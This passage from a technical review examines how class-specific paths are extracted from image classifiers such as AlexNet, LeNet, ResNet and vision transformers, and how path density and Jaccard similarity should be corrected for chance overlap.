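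Later work tried to make such detectors better at rejecting images of other classes. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) describes a procedure that finds the part of the network responsible for one class and then adds back a limited part that responds to other classes. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, instead learned on-off masks for all the classes together, so that the cat detector had to score lower than the dog detector on pictures of dogs. Each detector kept 36.88% of the filters on average, and recombining them into a full classifier lowered accuracy by only 0.58%. Each detector also has a few newly trained layers on top, which may do part of the classification.

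CNNSplitter, an earlier version by Qi and colleagues, searched for masks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects masks and varies them at random. Its objective rewarded detectors for differing from one another. This may be useful for engineering, but it means that low overlap between those detectors would be poor evidence that the original network keeps its classes apart.

### Predicting the path with a second network

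The methods described so far start over for each new image or class. In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023) train a second network, GEN-CNP, to predict the path. It takes the classifier's activations from all layers as input and outputs a one or a zero for every unit. The correct paths are unknown, so the training loss again combines the mismatch in the classifier's output with a penalty for the units kept. Once trained, GEN-CNP predicts the path for a new image in a single run, and path size can vary between images.

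To build a class path, Lin and colleagues count how often each unit appears in the paths for that class's images and keep the units that appear in more than a chosen share of them, such as 70%. This leaves out units that appear in only a few paths, which a union would include.

On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy was 77.12% with its activations restricted to the paths GEN-CNP predicted, and 77.46% without this restriction. With learned gates at the same average density, accuracy was almost as high (76.79%), but confidence in the network's correct answers fell by an average of 48.0 points, compared with 14.4 with GEN-CNP. Paths for images of the same class had an average similarity of 18.0% with GEN-CNP and 15.6% with learned gates.

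The CIFAR-10 result is a better guide than the apparently clearer ImageNet result, where the same comparison gave 60.0% and 19.4%. To save computing time, Lin and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images to 32 pixels and both trained and tested the classifiers on the validation set. Their AlexNet scored 99.93%, where a normal one scores about 56%, so the ImageNet paths show how a network handles pictures it has memorised.

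GEN-CNP has another drawback for studying depth. It combines information from all layers before choosing units in any of them, and Lin and colleagues designed it to carry class information from the deep layers back to the early ones. Two cat pictures may therefore get similar early paths because the second network has already classified both as cats.

Lin and colleagues also ran each CIFAR-10 image through the path for its own class. AlexNet then labelled 100% of the images correctly, up from its usual 77.46%, and they suggest that this is because the path leaves out noisy units. But choosing the cat path for a cat picture requires already knowing the correct label. A path that produced "cat" for every image would also score 100% on cats, so a fair test has to include pictures of other classes, as Yu and colleagues and Zhang did.

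### The methods compared

The times for AlexNet in the table come from the comparison by Qiu and colleagues.

| Method | What it selects | Image or class | What it preserves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward tracing (Qiu and colleagues) | Units, synapses and weights | Image, then union for a class | A set share of each kept unit's value | One run plus sorting; 1.4 s per image on AlexNet |
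| Learned gates (Wang and colleagues) | Channels, with graded values | Image | All class probabilities, with the same top prediction | 30 steps per image; 106 s on AlexNet |
| On-off masks (Zhang) | Nodes of a vision transformer | Class | Whether the class beats its strongest rival | Training one mask per class |
| Scoring and pruning (Andrade and Konkle) | Weights | Class | Accuracy with one output unit replaced | Scores from a few images, then repeated accuracy tests |
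| Filter selection (Yu and colleagues) | Filters in the last six convolutional layers | Class | Ability to accept one class and reject the rest, checked afterwards | Scoring only, with no retraining |
| GEN-CNP (Lin and colleagues) | Units | Image, then frequency cutoff for a class | All class probabilities | Training a second network, then one run per image |

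## How are density and similarity measured, and when do they mislead?

Once a method has extracted the paths, density and similarity are measured by counting. The results are harder to interpret, because small paths overlap less than large ones regardless of class. Both measures also depend on choices that papers don't always report.

### The measures on a toy layer

Suppose a convolutional layer has a single filter of five weights, a to e, applied at two positions. The layer then has 10 synapses, and "a2" is the one that uses weight a at position 2. The table shows, for each class, the percentage of images whose paths include each synapse.

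| Synapse | Cat | Dog | Truck | Classes using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| b1 | 90% | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| c1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d1 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 1 |
| e1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| c2 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| d2 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 1 |
| e2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each class path is a union of image paths, it includes every synapse with a percentage above zero. The cat path is then {a1, b1, c1, a2}, the dog path {a1, b1, a2, c2} and the truck path {a1, d1, b2, d2}.

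Let $P^l$ be the part of a path in layer $l$ and $N^l$ everything in that layer, counted in either weights or synapses. The density of the layer and of the whole network are

$$D^l = \frac{|P^l|}{|N^l|} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\sum_l |P^l|}{\sum_l |N^l|}$$

Each of the three class paths has 4 of the 10 synapses and 3 of the 5 weights, so its synapse density is 40% and its weight density is 60%.

The Jaccard similarity of two class paths $A$ and $B$ is

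$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Cats and dogs share three of the five synapses that either uses, so their similarity is 0.6. Cats and trucks share one of seven, so theirs is 0.14. Counting weights instead of synapses raises the similarity to 0.5 for cats and trucks and to 1 for cats and dogs, which use the same weights at partly different positions.

Qiu and colleagues compare an image with a class by measuring the share of the image path $S$ that lies inside the class path $P$, or $|S \cap P| / |S|$. Suppose a truck photograph, altered so that the network labels it "cat", has the path {a1, b1, d1, d2}. Half of this path lies inside the cat path, and three quarters lies inside the truck path. Jaccard similarity would work badly here because a class path is usually far larger than an image path. For example, the path {a1, c1} of an ordinary cat picture lies entirely inside the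 cat path, but its Jaccard similarity to that path is only 0.5.

This share also has a chance level, which is the density of the class path. A class path that contains 93% of a layer will contain, on average, 93% of a random image path. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) uses density as the chance level for a related kind of overlap, and random selections of weights in real networks scored close to it.

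The last column of the table counts the classes that use each synapse. Its average, 1.2, is the number of classes (3) times the average density (0.4). This relation holds for any set of paths, so the average gives no information beyond the density. The spread of the counts is informative because it distinguishes synapses that every class uses from those that only one uses.

All of these measures treat b1 as part of both the cat path and the dog path, although it matters for 90% of cat pictures and only 10% of dog pictures. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, keep the frequencies instead of merging the paths. If connection $k$ matters for a share $p_k$ of one class's images and $q_k$ of another's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classes is

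$$\sum_k \left[\, p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} + (1-p_k) \ln \frac{1-p_k}{1-q_k} \,\right]$$

For cats against dogs, a1 adds nothing, because its frequency is the same for both. b1 adds 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 1.76. c1 makes the sum infinite, because it matters for half of the cat pictures and no dog pictures. Replacing every zero with 1% gives a divergence of 4.0 for cats against dogs and 10.8 for cats against trucks. Using 0.1% instead would raise the figure for cats against dogs to 5.2, so the result depends partly on an arbitrary constant. Larger layers also tend to have larger sums. To judge what counts as a large divergence, Khaitan and Banerjee compute it for untrained networks and for a network trained on shuffled labels.

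### How much would two random paths overlap?

Suppose that two paths each include every connection in a layer with probability $d$, independently of each other. A given connection is in both paths with probability $d^2$, and in at least one of them with probability $2d - d^2$. The expected similarity is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{d^2}{2d - d^2} = \frac{d}{2-d}$$

If two paths with different densities $d_1$ and $d_2$ overlap only by chance, their expected Jaccard similarity is $d_1 d_2 / (d_1 + d_2 - d_1 d_2)$. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove this formula in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They wrote for ecologists, who use Jaccard similarity to test whether two species tend to live in the same places.

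In AlexNet, Andrade and colleagues found that the average class path keeps about 93% of the weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth. If every class's connections were chosen at random at these densities, similarity would still fall from 0.93/1.07 = 0.87 in the first layer to 0.052/1.948 = 0.03 in the sixth, which would look like classes separating with depth. Similarity can fall for the same reason when paths thin out during training. A fall in similarity is evidence of specialisation only if chance overlap doesn't account for it.

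Correcting for chance overlap can also reveal sharing that is easy to miss in the raw figure. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) compares networks that were trained on images selected by six different procedures and then pruned to 5% of their weights. Their similarity was about 0.25, which is roughly ten times the chance overlap of 0.026 at that density but might have looked low without the correction.

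Ecologists have had the same problem. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* (Mainali, Bewick and colleagues, 2017) reports that the standard test assumed every species occupies half of all sites, which makes the similarity expected by chance 0.33 for every pair. Two common species then seem to attract each other and two rare ones seem to avoid each other, even if all are scattered at random.

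Statistical significance doesn't help much, because layers are so large that even a tiny difference from chance is significant. By Chung and colleagues' formula for the variance, two random paths with a density of 5% in a layer of a million connections have an expected similarity of 0.0256, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. A similarity of 0.028 would be about five standard deviations above chance, yet the paths would share almost no more connections than random ones. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) tested the overlap between pruned networks layer by layer and found that nearly 100% of the overlaps differed significantly from chance.

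It is more useful to ask how far similarity is from chance, but there are several ways to measure this. Suppose two classes have a similarity of 0.93 in a dense layer and 0.10 in a sparse one:

| | Density 93% | Density 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed similarity | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Chance overlap | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Observed minus chance | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Observed divided by chance | 1.07 | 3.9 |
| Observed minus chance, as a share of the maximum possible | 0.47 | 0.08 |

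The difference, which Chung and colleagues use, is about the same in both layers. The ratio makes the sparse layer look far more shared, but in the dense layer it could never exceed 1.15. The measure in the last row makes the dense layer look more shared. I don't think any of these measures is simply the right one, so it is best to report the observed similarity and the chance overlap side by side.

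### Where the random baseline goes wrong

The formula assumes that a random path could contain any synapse in the layer, but no class in the toy layer uses e1 or e2. The chance overlap of two class paths is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 when all 10 synapses are counted. If we count only the 8 that at least one class uses, density rises to 50% and chance overlap to 0.33. Adding unused synapses to the layer wouldn't change the observed similarities, but it would lower the chance level and so make the classes look more alike relative to chance.

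For LeNet, Qiu and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.5 between digits and call it path specialisation, because two digits share only about half of the synapses they use between them. The overall path contains 13.8% of LeNet's synapses, so no class path can be denser than that, and paths drawn at random from the whole network would have a similarity of at most 0.07, far less than the digits have. But if random paths were drawn only from the overall path, and each digit's path filled two thirds of it, chance similarity would be exactly 0.5. With random paths restricted this way, whether the digits share more than chance depends on the size of their paths, which Qiu and colleagues don't give.

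Differences in density between layers cause a similar problem. Suppose a network has two equally large layers, and every class path keeps 90% of the connections in one and 10% in the other. The density for the whole network is 50%, and two random paths drawn at that density throughout would have a similarity of about 0.33. But two random paths with the density of each layer preserved would share (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of the connections and together cover (0.99 + 0.19)/2 = 59%, so their similarity would be 0.69. A random baseline for the whole network therefore has to keep the density of each layer.

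Zhang finds that 2.66% of the vision transformer's nodes appear in at least 90% of the class paths, about 14 times as many as for random paths of the same sizes. At an average density of 15%, random paths spread evenly over the network would have practically no such shared core. Zhang's random paths therefore presumably kept the number of nodes in each part of the network, which makes the 14-fold difference more meaningful. Pruning at random and measuring the overlap is a simple way to get a baseline for each layer. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) includes random pruning in a layer-by-layer comparison of pruning methods on AlexNet.

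The median number of classes per connection can understate how much class paths overlap, because some connections in a layer serve many more classes than others. Andrade and colleagues report that the median connection in AlexNet's sixth layer serves 3 classes out of 1,000. But the layer's average density is 5.2%, so the average connection must serve 52. If half of the connections serve 3 classes or fewer, the other half must serve at least 101 on average. So although most connections in this layer are quite specialised, two classes would share, on average, nearly twice as many connections as chance predicts, or more.

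A stricter baseline would shuffle the paths while preserving the size of each path and the number of classes that use each connection. Comparing the real paths with the shuffled ones can show which pairs of classes overlap more than expected, given that some connections are used by many classes. Because the shuffle doesn't change the average number of connections that two classes share, this comparison can't test whether classes share a lot overall.

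### Choices that change the numbers

Merging more images makes class paths larger and more alike. If every synapse matters for a random 1% of images, whatever the class, two single images have a similarity of about 0.005, but two class paths merged from 100 images each have a similarity of 0.46. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of images from each class. Qiu and colleagues merge only images that the network classifies correctly, so a class path could grow during training just because the network has become more accurate.

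Weight density and synapse density can move in opposite directions. Suppose training changes the path for one class in the toy layer from {a1, a2, d1, d2} to {a1, b2, d1}. Its synapse density falls from 40% to 30%, while its weight density rises from 40% to 60%, because the path uses more of the filter's weights but each at fewer positions. Qiu and colleagues saw weight density start to rise late in the training of a ResNet, after synapse density had stopped falling. Counts of weights and nodes can also change in opposite directions. After pruning a vision transformer, Zhang found that its class paths contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights but slightly more nodes. The paths also made up at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they had of all the weights before pruning, so density depends on whether the total includes deleted weights.

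**Thresholds.** Suppose four connections in one layer have importance scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four in the next have 5, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping the best half of all eight leaves 75% of the first layer and 25% of the second. Keeping the best half of each layer leaves 50% of both. Keeping a fixed share of each layer can't show whether paths become sparser with depth. A single threshold can, but only if scores in different layers are comparable. Andrade and Konkle rescale the scores in the fully connected layers to run from 0 to 1, so the rescaled scores depend on the most extreme ones. Andrade and colleagues decide how much to prune in each layer based on the loss that further pruning would cause.

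Thresholds can also differ between classes. In one vision transformer in *Seeing Through Circuits*, the standard poodle's threshold is nearly four times the miniature poodle's. Different thresholds are reasonable if the aim is to make both paths work well, but they may give paths of unequal size, which limits their similarity. If one path has a density of 5% and the other 20%, their similarity can't exceed 0.25, even if the smaller path lies inside the larger one. Making the paths equally faithful, as Zhang does by trimming them, is fairer than using one threshold, though it doesn't make them equally large.

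**Layer size.** The three fully connected layers of the original AlexNet hold about 96% of its weights but only 8% of its synapses, while the first layer has 0.06% of the weights and 15% of the synapses. This is why Andrade and colleagues can report that a class path keeps 93% of the first layer but 6% of the network. The sixth layer has 62% of the weights, so the figure for the whole network mostly reflects that layer. Layer size affects similarity in the same way. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) measures similarity both for the whole network and layer by layer.

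Extracting the path for one class twice, from different images, gives two different paths. Their similarity was only 0.6 to 0.8 in *Seeing Through Circuits*, so a similarity of 0.7 between two classes might be as high as the method can measure. If the ceiling is 0.7 and the chance overlap is 0.05, an observed similarity of 0.4 is a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling, rather than 40% of the way to identical paths. The ceiling also depends on the images, and the voting procedure in *Certified Circuits* is one way to raise it.

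In the last layer, each output unit has its own incoming weights, so a path traced back from the cat unit shares no weights there with a path from the dog unit. Their similarity in that layer is therefore exactly 0, even if both output units rely on the same units below. Density is also limited. In AlexNet, each class has 4,096 of the layer's roughly 4.1 million weights, so density can't exceed 0.1%. A graph of either measure by depth will end in a sharp drop, even in an untrained network. Comparing the units that feed the last layer avoids this problem, as does recording the contributions to every output unit, as in Khaitan and Banerjee's method.

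### What to report alongside path similarity

Anyone who reports how similar class paths are should also give:

- whether the count is of weights, synapses, units or channels, and whether the total includes deleted ones
- the density of the paths and their chance overlap in each layer
- which connections the random paths could contain
- the number of images per class and the rule for merging them
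- the thresholds for each layer and class, and how faithful the resulting paths are
- the similarity of two paths extracted for the same class from different images
- whether the figures include the last layer

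## How do paths change from the first layer to the last?

Most of the evidence seems to fit the routing view's prediction that class paths overlap less and less with depth. But paths also become sparser with depth, which would lower their overlap even if the network didn't separate the classes at all.

### Dense first layers and skip connections

Qiu and colleagues measured path density in each layer of two networks. In LeNet, the first convolutional layer is much denser than the later ones. In ResNet-50, the first two layers are dense, and so are the layers just before a skip connection. They explain the dense first layers by saying that shallow layers extract features that different classes share.

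Density alone can't confirm this explanation. If each of the ten digits used a separate tenth of a layer, the overall path would fill the layer even though no two digits shared any of it. High density implies sharing only when it is measured on single-class paths, since two paths that each fill more than half of a layer must overlap. Qiu and colleagues don't say whether their layer-by-layer figures are for the overall path or for single-class paths.

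The extraction rule could also make the first layer dense. A weight enters the path if any of its synapses does. The original LeNet-5 uses each weight at 784 positions in its first convolutional layer, at 100 in its second and once in its fully connected layers. If each synapse independently had a 0.1% chance of entering the path, the path would include 54% of the weights in the first convolutional layer, 10% in the second and 0.1% in a fully connected layer.

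Counting synapses avoids this problem but not another. Above the first layer, synapses with negative weights can never enter a path, because their inputs are never negative. But researchers often shift pixel values so that they average zero, which makes dark pixels negative. A negative weight in the first layer can then make a positive contribution, so every synapse there may be eligible, compared with perhaps half of those in higher layers. This difference can't explain why the second layer of ResNet-50 is dense. Repeating the extraction on an untrained network would show how much of the pattern comes from the extraction rule.

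The higher path density in the layers before a skip connection could result from how Qiu and colleagues select units. Their rule puts a unit in the path if either of the two layers it feeds selects it. If each layer selects 20% of the units independently, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of them end up in the path. The layer that computes these units then has more units to trace back from, so its own density nearly doubles. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that skip connections help paths to form, as well as helping the network to train. They could rule out the simpler explanation by counting only the units that the next layer selects, or by comparing ResNet-50 with an equally deep network without skip connections.

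### A thousand paths through AlexNet

Andrade and colleagues extracted 1,000 class paths from AlexNet, one per ImageNet class. They scored connections by activation and gradient, as in the earlier work, but changed the pruning in two ways.

The first change was to prune positive and negative connections separately, which keeps excitation and inhibition in balance. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 8, 6, 5 and 1 from its positive connections and −4, −3, −3 and −2 from its negative ones, for a total of 8, and half of the eight connections must be pruned. Keeping the four highest contributions gives 20, and keeping the four largest regardless of sign gives 8 + 6 + 5 − 4 = 15. Keeping the larger half of each sign gives 8 + 6 − 4 − 3 = 7, close to the original 8.

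The balance of positive and negative weights may also affect what the path can detect. According to *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* (2026), positive weights emphasise objects, while negative weights carry information about context. Pruning that removes mostly negative weights might therefore leave a path that recognises a crocodile's teeth but makes little use of the background.

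The other change concerns how much to prune each layer. Andrade and Konkle had pruned the fully connected layers first, so their paths could look sparse near the output simply because pruning started there. Andrade and colleagues instead use the marginal loss, the extra loss that pruning a layer slightly more would cause. If deleting another slice of the first layer would raise the loss by 0.05, and deleting one from the sixth would raise it by 0.001, it makes sense to prune the sixth.

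The resulting paths keep about 6% of the network on average. Density still declines through the convolutional layers, from about 93% in the first layer to 5.2% in the sixth, the first fully connected layer. The order of pruning can no longer explain this decline.

The percentages can give the wrong idea of where the path's connections are, because the layers differ so much in size. The table uses the layer sizes of the original AlexNet.

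| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layer | 34,848 | 37.7 million |
| Density of the average class path | 93% | 5.2% |
| Weights kept | 32,000 | 2.0 million |
| Synapses per weight | 3,025 | 1 |
| Synapses kept | 98 million | 2.0 million |

The path keeps about 60 times as many weights in layer 6 as in layer 1, and layer 6 supplies over half of all the weights in the path. But the path keeps about 50 times as many synapses in layer 1 as in layer 6. On average, a layer 6 unit keeps more incoming weights (479 of 9,216) than a layer 1 filter does (338 of 363).

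The table also suggests a reason for the decline in density that is unrelated to classes. Deleting one weight in layer 1 cuts 3,025 synapses, while deleting one in layer 6 cuts only one. Pruning by marginal loss would therefore probably spare layer 1 even if every class used both layers in the same way. Pruning AlexNet once for all 1,000 classes together would test this. If that network also kept nearly all of layer 1 and very little of layer 6, the decline would mostly reflect how many spare weights each layer has.

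### What does a median of three classes mean?

Sharing also declines with depth. By layer 6, the median connection belongs to only 3 of the 1,000 class paths, although the mean is 52. If each class's connections were chosen at random, nearly every connection would belong to between about 30 and 75 paths. The actual sharing is much less even, with most connections in almost no paths and a minority in very many.

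Class paths with this median and average could be very different or almost identical. If half of the connections serve 3 classes each and the other half serve 101, two class paths have an expected Jaccard similarity of only about 0.05. If instead 5% of the connections serve all 1,000 classes, half serve 3 classes each and the rest serve none, the median is still 3 and the average is still about 52, but the expected similarity is 0.94.

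After correcting for chance overlap, the decline in sharing is therefore not evidence that classes separate. The average number of classes per connection falls from 930 in layer 1 to 52 in layer 6, but this simply reflects the fall in density, and class paths in layer 6 overlap more than random ones. The number of classes sharing each connection still varies more than chance would predict.

Even so, a connection that serves 3 classes might not be specialised for them. Suppose that 6% of the connections in each class path in layer 6 got in by accident. In each path, these would make up about 0.3% of the layer, so over 1,000 paths the typical connection would get in by accident about 3 times. An error of 6% would not be unusual. In the vision transformers of *Seeing Through Circuits*, two paths for the same class had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that 11% to 25% of each path was missing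 from the other. Andrade and colleagues report that their paths are more consistent than earlier ones, but the best check would be to extract all 1,000 paths again from different images. A specialised connection should appear in the paths for the same 3 classes both times.

Andrade and colleagues also combined the paths of all animate classes, such as animals, into one group and those of all inanimate classes into another. The two groups grow more separate through the early convolutional layers. In the later fully connected layers, the connections divide into two clusters, and many are used almost exclusively by either animate or inanimate classes.

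Chance accounts for part of this pattern too. In layer 1, the average connection serves 930 classes, too many to belong to just one group, so separation can hardly do anything but increase in later layers. In layer 6, a connection that serves one class always looks exclusive to one group. If half of all classes were animate, a connection that served three random classes would have a one in four chance of looking exclusive too. For a connection that serves 50 classes, the chance is practically zero. The division is therefore convincing if it also appears among widely shared connections, which matter most for overlap.

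Classes can also share a unit but reach it by different connections. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin and colleagues studied a filter in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that responds to both terriers and metal lines. They pruned the network separately for each kind of image and found clearly distinct paths, which suggests that the filter isn't responding to a common feature that people don't notice. If it were, a path that preserves the response to terriers should also preserve the response to metal lines. Counting shared units would have missed this difference, so the depth at which two classes separate can depend on whether we count units or connections.

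### Do images of one class use the same channels?

Wang and colleagues used their learned gates to test whether images of the same class have similar paths in each layer. They grouped all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by their gates in one layer of VGG-16 at a time, without using the class labels. They then compared the groups with the true classes using two scores: homogeneity, which is highest when each group contains only one class, and completeness, which is highest when all the images of a class are in the same group. Both scores increase with depth across the 13 convolutional layers. In a two-dimensional map of the gates, the classes are already partly separate by the tenth layer.

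These scores aren't corrected for chance. If Wang and colleagues made 1,000 groups, to match the 1,000 classes, random groups would have a homogeneity of about 0.44, because a random group of 50 images contains nearly 50 different classes, far fewer than all 1,000. A score slightly above 0.4 in an early layer may therefore mean that the gates contain no class information. As long as the number of groups was the same for every layer, the chance level was also the same, and the increase with depth is real.

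This result may not be entirely due to the classes, however. VGG-16 has 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its last, so the deeper layers have more gates for telling images apart. Repeating the grouping with 64 randomly chosen channels from each layer would remove this advantage. The result also concerns how similar the gates are within a class, not how much they differ between classes. Even if cat images all have nearly the same gates, dog images might differ from them in only a few channels.

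Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, traced paths in the opposite direction, from each pixel towards the output. They used versions of VGG-16 trained on small images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. In each layer, they grouped the pixels whose strongest pathways led to the same channel, and called each group a "part". A picture of a car had at least five parts in an early layer, such as the car's body and the background, but typically only three in the last pooling layer.

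This narrowing is weak evidence about class paths. In the last pooling layer, each channel has only one position, so pixels from across the picture end up at the same units regardless of class. The method also adds 1 to every weight before tracing a pixel. A weight of −0.05 becomes 0.95 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 1.05, so inhibitory connections count nearly as much as excitatory ones.

Lyu and colleagues found that the main pathways for six frog pictures coincided in some shallow layers, while those for pictures from different classes did not. This agreement is probably not specific to frogs, though it seems to contradict the routing view by suggesting that classes have their own paths early on. The four channels they list as common to the frogs are also the leading channels, in the same four layers, for a deer picture they use in another experiment. One of these channels responds to backgrounds.

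### Experts in a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no filters that shrink the image step by step, so we can use it to test whether the pattern depends on convolution. Each of its blocks contains a small fully connected network that processes every image patch separately. In *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) split these networks into "experts", or groups of units that each handle a particular kind of patch. They clustered patches by the activations each patch produced. For each cluster, they built an expert from the units whose activations varied most, taking just enough units to account for 80% of the variance. A new patch goes to the expert whose typical input it most resembles.

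The transformer has 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. The clustering found no distinct groups in blocks 0 to 5, roughly nine experts in block 6 and roughly thirteen in block 11. In block 6, patches from pictures of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs were spread fairly evenly over the experts. In block 11, many of the patches from each class went to a few experts. The experts' typical inputs also became less alike. Five experts in block 6 had typical inputs with similarities above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction, while two experts in block 11 had typical inputs almost unrelated to most of the others.

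Trucks were an exception. In both blocks, images of fire engines, garbage trucks, pickups and tow trucks used much the same experts as each other and as ImageNet images in general. Berisha and colleagues suggest that pictures of trucks contain features that are common in many classes. Specialisation by block 11 therefore varies between classes, which an average over all of them could hide.

The method can't find an expert for a single class, because Berisha and colleagues required each cluster to contain at least 0.6% of the patches, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes supplies only about 0.1%. The early blocks could therefore contain small class-specific groups of units that the clustering misses. The experts can also share units, so two classes that use different experts may still have overlapping paths. The experiment gives good evidence that routing becomes more class-specific between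 blocks 6 and 11, but that increase can't be corrected for chance without figures for the overlap between experts in each block.

### When do images of one class come together?

Other researchers look at activations instead of paths, and find the layer where these become similar for images of the same class. This is only indirect evidence about paths. If classes had separate paths, their activations should separate too, but activations can also separate when classes share a path. For example, if a cat picture gives two units activations of 5 and 1 and a dog picture gives them 1 and 5, the pictures are easy to tell apart although both use the same two units.

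In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues studied ResNet-152 with 90,000 images from 300 ImageNet classes. For each image, they found the 30 images with the most similar activations and counted how many belonged to the same class. The share rose from 10% at layer 142 to 72% at layer 152, the last layer. It also rose sharply near the end of ten other networks, including VGG and ResNet models of various depths.

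With 300 equally large classes, the share expected by chance is about 0.3%. The 10% at layer 142 is 30 times that, so class structure starts to form before the sharp rise. At layer 142, though, most images had almost no neighbours of their own class, while a few had many.

Doimo and colleagues also looked for dense clusters of images in each layer. The input had two main clusters, which roughly separated light pictures from dark ones. By layer 34 these had merged into one. At layer 97 there were again two large clusters, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts. These two still held 97% of the images at layer 142, then broke up into clusters for single classes within a few layers.

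Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters with the labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is corrected for chance. It is 0 if the clusters match the labels no better than random ones and 1 if they match perfectly. For the division into animals and artefacts, the index reached 0.22 between layers 97 and 142. For single classes, it stayed at about 0 until layer 142 and then rose to 0.55. Broad groups therefore appear before single classes even after correcting for chance. This order also makes the division between animate and inanimate connections in AlexNet more plausible, although the networks and measures are different.

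The jump at layer 142 may be partly due to the network's design. In ResNet-152, a new stage with a coarser image grid and more channels begins just after layer 142. Images normally kept about 95% of their neighbours from one layer to the next, but only 55% at this step. Doimo and colleagues compared the other networks mainly at the layers where the grid shrinks, so it is hard to tell whether the jump depends on depth or on the boundary between stages. The change was much smoother on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have fewer levels of categories.

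Reddy (2026), in *Diffusion Operator Geometry of Feedforward Representations*, found a similar increase in ResNet-18 with a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed number of neighbours. Imagine jumping from one image to another at random, with similar images more likely to be chosen. Reddy calculated the probability of landing on an image of the same class, using activations from the network's first layer and from the end of its last stage:

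| Dataset | First layer | Last stage | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.148 | 0.718 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.023 | 0.137 | 0.01 |

The increase is far larger than chance can explain on both datasets, and it held for three separately trained networks and five samples of images. Which dataset shows stronger separation depends on how we correct for chance. In the last stage, separation is 7 times the chance level for CIFAR-10 and 14 times for CIFAR-100. But as a share of the distance from chance to perfect separation, it is 69% for CIFAR-10 and only 13% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 networks still labelled 79% of test images correctly, so a classifier can work well without gathering each class into a tight group.

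Depth alone doesn't determine where classes come together. Classes separate late in ResNet-152, but Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found that they emerge more gradually in a vision transformer, with clusters appearing by the middle of the network. This agrees with Berisha and colleagues, who found experts from block 6 onwards. Doimo also found that images had neighbours of the same class in the middle layers of Image GPT, a network trained to generate images without any labels. We therefore may not be able to infer the layer where one network's class paths divide from measurements of a different, convolutional classifier.

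## Which classes share paths?

If classes share paths because they need the same features, the path for cats should overlap more with the path for dogs than with the path for trucks. Researchers have tested this by comparing whole paths for particular pairs of classes, since an average over all classes would hide the difference.

### Ten digits

Qiu and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.5 between the paths of different digits in LeNet, but some pairs are much more alike than others. The path for 1 is the least similar to the others, at about 0.35 on average, while 5 and 8 are the most similar pair, at about 0.6. Qiu and colleagues think these differences reflect the shapes of the digits.

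They describe the average overlap of 0.5 as low, but the digits' paths are only partly specialised. Two equally large paths with an overlap of 0.5 share two thirds of their synapses. Random paths drawn from the whole network would overlap by at most 0.07. Random paths that matched the density of the real ones in each layer would overlap more, because the real paths are much denser in LeNet's first layer than in the rest. If that layer held 30% of the network's synapses and each path used 40% of that layer's synapses, the chance overlap would be about 0.2, still well below 0.5.

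If the random paths are drawn only from the overall path, the comparison depends on the sizes of the class paths, which are unreported but can be bounded. If all ten are equally large and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, each must contain between 25% and 70% of the overall path. Smaller paths couldn't cover the overall path while overlapping so much, and larger ones would have to overlap more. Random paths of these sizes would have a similarity between 0.14 and 0.54, so the digits probably share more than chance by this standard too, unless their paths are near the top of the size range.

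The low similarity for the digit 1 may be partly due to the size of its path. If that path has half as many synapses as another digit's path, a similarity of 0.35 would mean that 78% of the path for 1 lies inside the other path. By that measure, 1 would share more of its path than most digits do.

The position of the ink also affects which digits share paths. If blank pixels enter the network as zeros, their synapses contribute nothing and never join a path, so two digits can share a first-layer synapse only if both sometimes have ink at the same pixel. Some of the similarity between 5 and 8 may therefore come from where people draw the strokes. Comparing weights instead of synapses would largely remove this effect.

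### From superclasses to a thousand classes

Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-100. They compared 15 classes from three superclasses: flowers, large outdoor scenes and a group of vehicles. Classes from the same superclass had more similar paths than classes from different ones, although the method had no information about the superclasses. But the three superclasses differ in colour, layout, background and much else, so the comparison can't show which differences matter.

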